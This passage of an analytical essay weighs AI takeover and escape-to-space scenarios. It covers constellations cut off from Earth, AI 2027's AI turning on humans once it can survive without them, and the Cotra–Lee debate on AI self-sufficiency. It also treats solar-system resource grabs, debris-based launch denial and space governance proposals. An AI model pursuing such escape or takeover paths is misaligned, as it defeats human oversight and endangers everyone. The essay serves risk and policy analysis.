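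Orbital data centers depend on factories on Earth to build them, launches to replace about a fifth of the fleet every year, and ground stations to connect them to Earth's networks. Without ground stations, the computers could keep running and exchange data by laser, but the fleet would lose most of its customers and its means of directing anything on the ground. Gopalan and Honnappa (2026) point out in *Averting 'Gravity'* that an attacker can disable a constellation either by destroying a large share of its satellites or by cutting its links to the ground.

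Destroying satellites one at a time is expensive. Forethought puts the cost of an anti-satellite weapon at tens of millions of dollars, while a replacement satellite costs a few million. If each weapon costs $30 million and each new satellite $4 million, destroying a thousand satellites would cost $30 billion and replacing them would cost $4 billion. Forethought thinks the defender of a large constellation probably has the advantage because of this difference in cost and because it can launch replacements in batches.

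That advantage belongs to whoever owns the factories and rockets. An AI cut off from Earth can't buy replacements, so every loss is permanent. Thirty billion dollars is also only about 0.1% of American output, and a government facing a hostile superintelligence would surely pay it. Shooting down a million satellites individually would cost $30 trillion, about a year of American output, but a cut-off fleet of that size would lose 9% of its chips in the first year even if no one attacked it.

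Debris is a better reason for governments to hesitate. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a test, creating more than 3,500 pieces of debris, of which about 2,100 are still in orbit, according to Gopalan and Honnappa. A thousand such breakups would add 3.5 million pieces to the roughly 10,000 that trackers now follow. The debris would threaten everyone's satellites, including the attacker's, and nobody has yet removed any debris from orbit.

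Gopalan and Honnappa also modeled how such damage could persist. Working satellites can dodge debris, but they can track only a limited number of close approaches at once. As fragments accumulate, the satellites avoid a smaller share of collisions, and each collision adds more fragments. In the model, an orbit can settle at either a low or a high level of debris with the same number of launches. In the examples, launches had to fall by 15 to 39% for the orbit to return to the low level. The model is too simplified to forecast a real attack, but it shows how a short conflict could leave an orbit spoiled long after the fighting ended.

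Large fleets may create this problem without a war. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) calculates that several existing and planned constellations are large enough to cause unstable or runaway debris growth, even if they start in a clean orbit.

Debris would be a bigger problem for an AI confined to orbit than for its opponents. Rockets from Earth cross a debris-filled band of altitudes in minutes, while the AI's satellites would have to stay there and use up fuel to avoid collisions. Governments may also have ways to disable satellites that create less debris. China, Russia and the United States are developing spacecraft that can approach and disable others at close range, though disabling a whole constellation this way would take a large investment.

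*AI takeover using space assets* considers a superintelligent AI that controls hundreds or thousands of satellites but has no robots or factories on Earth. It concludes that the AI could cause widespread disruption but not gain lasting control, because its position "can only degrade" while people on the ground repair and adapt. Earth is much less dependent on satellites than they are on it. A complete GPS outage would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, roughly a tenth of the daily cost of COVID-19, and satellites carry less than 5% of the world's communications. The argument is a good one for today's satellites, but it would not apply to an AI with a self-sufficient factory on the Moon, which current anti-satellite weapons could not easily reach. Nobody knows how to build such a factory.

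### Winning on Earth first

An AI that already commands robots and factories on Earth avoids most of these limits because it can supply itself. The best-known scenario of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, both countries set up special economic zones where AI directs factory construction. Most of the new industrial capacity is used to expand capacity further.

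| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| End of 2028 | The zones produce a million robots a month and could double in about a year without outside help |
| Late 2029 | New zones around the world speed up the manufacturing needed for space travel |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone |
| 2035 | Satellites made from trillions of tons of planetary material circle the Sun |

Space plays no part in the AI's victory. A footnote gives "For the resources" as the reason to colonize space and lists Mercury and the asteroids as possible sources. In the other ending, where people keep control of their AI, the rockets also start launching around 2030, after robots have become common on Earth.

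Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the AI waits to turn on humans until it has "automated enough of the economy to survive without us", which could be as early as 2030. He describes the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the team considers plausible.

Some of the team's forecasts have since moved closer to the story. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A similar milestone occurs in the story in March 2027, more than a year before the new median.

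The assumption that the zones double in about a year agrees with Binder's estimate for an automated economy on Earth. AI 2027 gives a simpler reason for it, that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison is weaker evidence because a car factory does not make car factories, as Ford's River Rouge complex showed.

The date for the satellites is much harder to defend. Suppose the AI launches two trillion tonnes from Mercury. With Armstrong and Sandberg's seed and the eight-month doubling time their schedule implies, this would take about 14 years. To finish in five years at the same doubling time, the AI would need a seed about 11,000 times as large, weighing about 43 million tonnes. Launching that much even to low Earth orbit would take 430,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each. Faster doubling or much better rockets could shorten the schedule, but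 the story doesn't specify which.

A takeover on Earth also has a physical requirement, which Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, calls self-sufficiency. If every person suddenly died, the AIs and their machines would have to be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would need to run mines, power plants and chip factories, repair the robots that do the work, and find new materials when the old ones ran out. An AI that killed everyone before it could do this would eventually stop running.

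Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they disagree mainly about hardware. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do, so better AI could quickly make existing machines useful. Lee replies that a robot that breaks down every week is of little use however clever it is, and that human hands are still far better than mechanical ones.

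Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because chip production is so profitable, and expects more capable systems to work out the rest by trial and error.

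Cotra's reply seems fairly strong for chip factories, since their owners have strong reasons to automate them. It is weaker for the thousands of less profitable jobs on which the factories depend. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work, but someone still has to be there to do the last 1%. This is the closure problem applied to labor instead of materials, since an AI cannot do without people while every mine still needs a few of them.

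But the AI would not have to be fully self-sufficient to take power. Cotra considers it plausible that AI could keep firm control of the world while still relying on people for some physical work. An AI in space could not rely on people this way, because nobody is there to do the work.

The escape scenario requires the AI to solve the harder problem first, because it would have to build an industry in space from a seed instead of starting with the one that already works on Earth. An AI that could make a fully closed seed would probably already control a large industry on Earth, unless it had found a much simpler way to build. Cotra mentions one such way, in which superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves from common elements. If these machines could copy themselves from lunar rock, most of the growth times above would be large overestimates.

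An AI could also build up industry on Earth, lose a conflict there and then leave. Starting with a 100,000-tonne seed instead of a 100-tonne one would save it ten doublings, or 30 years at a three-year doubling time. This scenario is more plausible than one that starts from a few satellites, but it requires the AI to control a large share of Earth's factories and launch sites before it leaves.

Cotra expects that a self-sufficient AI population would eventually colonize space as it kept growing toward hard physical limits. If an AI had already taken over Earth, slow growth in space would delay that expansion, but it would not save the people in *AI 2027*, who die in 2030 whether the satellites around the Sun are ready in 2035 or 2085.

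## Claiming the solar system first: resource-grab scenarios

A country or company that wants the solar system for itself has an easier start than an escaped AI, because it can keep buying parts from Earth. Its rivals can buy them too, so a resource grab works only if the leader can make its lead permanent before anyone catches up.

### Three versions of the argument

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare claiming space to Russia's expansion. Helped by better weapons, Russia increased its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and it still benefits from that land despite its revolutions. They think the first country or company to exploit space could gain far more. It would also have an advantage because anyone who followed would have to lift machines out of Earth's gravity. The analogy is loose, since Russia needed some 350 years and had to hold its land with soldiers and settlers.

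Jordan Stone's forum post on three stages of competition gives space a larger role. Stone guesses there is a 70% chance that the contest for the long-term future is decided on Earth and a 30% chance that it is decided in the solar system, where the competition is over a Dyson swarm. In Stone's example, an asteroid-mining company with a five-year lead starts turning its rock into solar collectors, and nobody can catch up.

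Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, is mainly about Earth. Davidson expects advanced AI to make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, and illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is an economy's starting output, Y(t) its output after time t, and k a constant. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and everyone else with 40%. By the time the others have doubled their output, the leader has quadrupled its own, and its advantage has grown from 1.5 to 1 to 3 to 1. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe growth before physical limits set in.

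Davidson thinks space matters most once growth reaches those limits. The leader would then stop growing, and the others would catch up. But if it had already claimed the solar system while producing 90% of world output, its lead would be permanent. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources. If each country took resources in proportion to its output, space would preserve a lead won on Earth but not create one. Stone, by contrast, thinks a fairly weak country or company could win the lead in space.

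### What a head start is worth

If two industries both double every T years and one starts L years earlier, the earlier one is always 2^(L/T) times as large as the other.

| Doubling time | One-year head start | Five-year head start | Ten-year head start | Head start needed for 99% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 to 1 | 181 to 1 | 33,000 to 1 | 4.4 years |
| 1 year | 2 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 6.6 years |
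| 3 years | 1.3 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 20 years |
| 6 years | 1.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 40 years |

The first row uses the doubling time implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for Mercury, and the last two use the times that seemed plausible for early lunar industry.

If both industries grow until nothing is left to claim, the ratio also determines the final split. With a five-year head start, the leader ends up with 97% if industry doubles every year and 76% if it doubles every three years. A rival with the other 24% of the Sun's light would still have about 500 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it could probably defend itself.

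Stone's case for a large first-mover advantage depends on fast doubling. In Stone's model, the first collectors multiply about 80-fold in four years, which implies a doubling time of less than eight months. A rival who starts four years late therefore has to spend $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. If doubling took three years, the rival would need only about $1.3 billion, which many governments could afford.

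A late starter can also catch up by landing a larger seed. If industry doubles every three years, a rival that lands its seed five years after a 100-tonne one needs about 320 tonnes to match it. Delivery would cost $0.4 billion to $1.1 billion at the Starship costs estimated earlier, although the machines would probably cost far more.

The leader also has to keep doubling throughout its head start, and it will be the first to meet every unexpected problem. If a faulty refinery stops its growth for two years and the rival avoids the same mistake, a five-year lead shrinks to three. At one doubling a year, the leader goes from 32 times the rival's size to 8 times.

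A fixed yearly supply of imported chips would help the follower even more, because growth would become linear. If both industries grew linearly at the same rate from the start, a leader with a five-year lead would be twice the follower's size ten years after the leader began, but only 1.1 times its size after fifty.

### Copying the leader

Davidson finds imitation the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The leader has to invent each technology, while other countries can steal it, take apart a robot they have bought, or train their own AI on the outputs of the leader's AI. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. The new robots would then often be built abroad.

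Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips.

Machines already on the Moon would be harder to copy, since a rival can't buy one and take it apart. But the seed comes from factories on Earth, whose engineers can change jobs and whose suppliers may serve both sides. The rival can also skip designs that failed.

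Suppose a leader starts with 100 tonnes of machinery, and a rival starts five years later with 100 tonnes of an improved, faster-growing copy. If the leader's industry doubles every three years and the rival's every two, the rival catches up 15 years after the leader began, when each has 3,200 tonnes. If they double every 12 and nine months instead, the rival catches up after 20 years, when each has about 105 million tonnes. Fast growth therefore gives the leader more opportunity to use its advantage before losing it.

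### Keeping others out

An industry can be much larger than its rivals without controlling the solar system. Ceres, the largest asteroid, has about as much surface as Argentina, and a few thousand tonnes of machinery would occupy almost none of it. Control would be easier for a mature industry, because the four largest asteroids hold roughly 60% of the asteroid belt's mass.

Distance makes the machines, as well as the territory, harder to control. A radio signal takes 14 to 31 minutes to reach the middle of the asteroid belt, so an owner on Earth would have to leave most decisions to an AI on site. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI supporters could be easier to keep loyal than human ones, because a regime can save a loyal model and keep using identical copies. This assumes the regime can tell which model is loyal.

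Stone suggests that a swarm's owner could shade rivals by building closer to the Sun. This would work for a nearly complete swarm, but one covering 1% of the sky around the Sun would block only about 1% of a rival's light.

Stone also considers whether a company could hide a swarm behind an ordinary mining business, perhaps by turning thin collectors edge-on to Earth, but gives this only a 20% chance of working, and then only for a short time. That estimate may be too high for the asteroid belt, because the Sun and Earth are always in roughly the same direction from there. A collector facing the Sun would therefore have more than 90% of its width visible from Earth.

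A first mover could try to block launches from Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse, considers a scenario in which an owner sends out a self-sufficient seed and then fills low orbit with debris. A rocket crossing low orbit now has about a one in two million chance of a fatal collision. Moorhouse calculates that 6,000 tons of millimeter-sized fragments, or about 40 Starship loads, could raise the average to ten fatal collisions per flight. Rivals would then need about 15,000 launches for an even chance of getting one rocket through.

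These figures apply only if every fragment is the ideal size and every hit is fatal. Moorhouse expects the amount actually needed to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger, and thinks shielding could protect rockets against much of the debris. Small fragments also fall back to Earth, so the attacker would have to keep replacing them.

The debris would cut off the attacker's own supplies too. An industry that still imports its chips depends on launches from Earth, so this plan requires full closure, as an AI's escape does. Other ways of blocking launches might be more selective. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* mentions that armed forces probably already study how to stop missiles during launch, which is a similar problem.

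Rivals can interfere with launches as well. Moorhouse points out that launch sites are very hard to hide and easy to sabotage. Rivals could also send up spacecraft to delay the leader's industry without having to build one themselves. The risk of interference is a strong objection to a grab by a company or a small state, but a weaker one for the United States or China, because an attack on either country's launch sites could start a nuclear war.

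### Would growth on Earth decide the contest first?

In a comment on Stone's post, Davidson said that an economy has so much room to grow on Earth that one country might become dominant without going to space. Another commenter argued that anyone able to build self-replicating factories in space could also build them on Earth. Every country with the technology would then hurry to expand, because even a one-year delay would be a serious disadvantage, so no one would get a long head start.

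Stone replied that the first country to move into space might still gain an advantage, because Earth's growth must eventually slow. A weaker country could put its money into space while the stronger one concentrated on its economy at home.

That strategy looks poor if industry grows faster on Earth than in space, because a rival that waits can launch a much larger seed. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every three years grows to about 320 tonnes in five years. By then, an equally rich country whose economy and rocket production doubled every year could land 3,200 tonnes for the same share of its output. The first country wins only if space industry grows nearly as fast as Earth's, or if the second country waits until the first can keep it out.

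In Davidson's model of growth on Earth, a country that produces less than half of world output can't outgrow the others if they trade with one another. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson suggests that a similar rise could take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

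### What the law allows

The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space or any celestial body "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation ...". Article I gives every country free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

American law treats owning a space resource as separate from owning the place it comes from. The U.S. Code's *Asteroid resource and space resource rights* lets citizens own and sell the resources they recover commercially, as long as this is consistent with the country's international obligations. Supporters often compare this to fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. The comparison fails when a company mines an entire asteroid, because nothing is left for others to use.

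The 2015 American law is also vague about what counts as a resource. The Space Review, an online magazine, points out that the law's definition covers any nonliving resource in outer space, which would include land.

Countries that sign the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring space, agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation under the Outer Space Treaty. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill describes the Accords as non-binding and says it remains unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

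None of these rules limits how much one owner may extract or how many collectors it may put around the Sun. Stone notes that every step toward a swarm has a precedent. Space agencies have brought back asteroid samples and kept them, and the solar-powered Parker Solar Probe already orbits the Sun.

A much smaller grab could test the law sooner. The first operator on one of the small sunlit ridges near the Moon's poles could shade the rest of the ridge, making it useless to others, without claiming to own it. A rival could still visit under the treaty's free-access provision, but the ridge would remain shaded.

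The treaty is also fairly easy to leave, since withdrawal takes effect after one year's notice. A country planning a grab could give notice while its industry was still small, though this would at least warn its rivals.

### A company with both rockets and AI

Few organizations could send a seed into space. The venture capital firm a16z counts 14 that launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, of which four were American, six Chinese and four from the rest of the world. Launches were concentrated even within this group, with SpaceX alone making 165 that year. SpaceX also owns an AI laboratory, xAI.

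Forethought's study of orbital data centers put Starship's nearest competitors three to five years behind. If SpaceX used that time to start an industry in space, that industry would be 8 to 32 times as large as a competitor's if both doubled every year, but only 2 to 3.2 times as large if they doubled every three years. SpaceX could lengthen its lead by refusing to carry competitors' machines or charging them more, though it does not control Chinese rockets.

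Owning both a rocket business and an AI business also means SpaceX needs cooperation from fewer outsiders. It could launch a seed and run the machines with its own software, while a company with only one of the two businesses would need outside help with the other. SpaceX would still depend on many other suppliers, and on chip makers too, because its own chip project has no settled schedule.

The American government has the most direct control, since SpaceX can't launch from the United States without a license. It could also object on security grounds long before a lunar factory threatened anyone. But NASA relies on SpaceX for its own Moon plans, so stopping the company's rockets would disrupt them. A company could defend each step as ordinary business, especially under a law that encourages the extraction of space resources.

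In an appendix, Davidson concludes that one company could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world, but that this is unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Then, before competitors caught up, it would have to expand its machinery from perhaps $1 trillion to more than the $400 trillion that Davidson estimates everyone else has. If it had nine months, its machinery would have to double every month. At one doubling a year, the same growth would take more than eight and a half years, even if everyone else's machinery didn't grow at all.

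Davidson initially doubted that doubling would be this fast soon after AI reaches human level, but later judged it more plausible for the stronger AI that might follow. The company in Davidson's scenario would also have a trillion-dollar industrial base on Earth. A company with a 100-tonne seed would start much further behind, giving its government more time to intervene.

### Proposals, and when to act

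Most of the proposed rules are meant to delay large claims until governments have decided how to divide the resources. MacAskill lists outright bans on owning certain types or amounts of resources, rules that require several countries to approve a claim, and informal norms. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends working toward a shared international understanding of how the Outer Space Treaty applies to resource grabs made without a formal claim of ownership.

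Rules could also be agreed in advance but take effect only when needed. MacAskill suggests that they might apply once AI starts to improve itself very rapidly, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. From 1%, a space economy would need between six and seven doublings to match an Earth economy that wasn't growing, which would take nearly seven years if it doubled every year and about 20 if it doubled every three years. Governments would have time to enforce an existing rule, but perhaps not to negotiate a new one.

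The 1% threshold would need a careful definition. Satellite television and navigation count toward most measures of the space economy, but they don't make it easier to occupy an asteroid. A threshold based on the mass of machinery built from material found in space, or on how quickly that mass doubles, would give better warning.

Because nobody yet knows how best to share space resources, MacAskill favors agreements that expire unless governments renew them. His model is Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. MacAskill suggests 20 years as a possible term, but an industry that doubled every year would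 grow about a millionfold in that time. A term based on the amount of computation performed, which he also suggests, would adapt better to fast growth.

Enforcement could begin on the ground with inspections of rocket payloads. Moorhouse proposes international inspections to address debris, similar to those for nuclear materials, and inspectors could also look for factory seeds. A 100-tonne seed bound for the Moon would be difficult to hide because it would need about nine tanker flights besides its own launch. But a heavily automated factory might look much like an ordinary mining base, so inspectors would have to know what its machines could build.

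MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start early for two reasons. Countries may accept limits more readily while none of them knows who will lead, since a guaranteed share is safer than a small chance of taking everything. Early rules can also last a long time. Writing in March 2025, they expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, based partly on correspondence with senior international officials. They noted that the last comparably important agreement had lasted almost 60 years with little change.

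There is a stronger case for hurrying to write the rules for space than for hurrying to build industry there. If space industry doubles every three years, governments will have decades to respond to a first mover, but they may write the rules on asteroid mining long before then. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* estimates that only 400 to 500 people work directly on governing space, and that fewer than five of them study its long-term consequences. It suggests that agreement may be easiest on questions that aren't yet urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. MacAskill proposes a clause in any new treaty requiring international consent for such missions, and expects little opposition while nobody can launch one.
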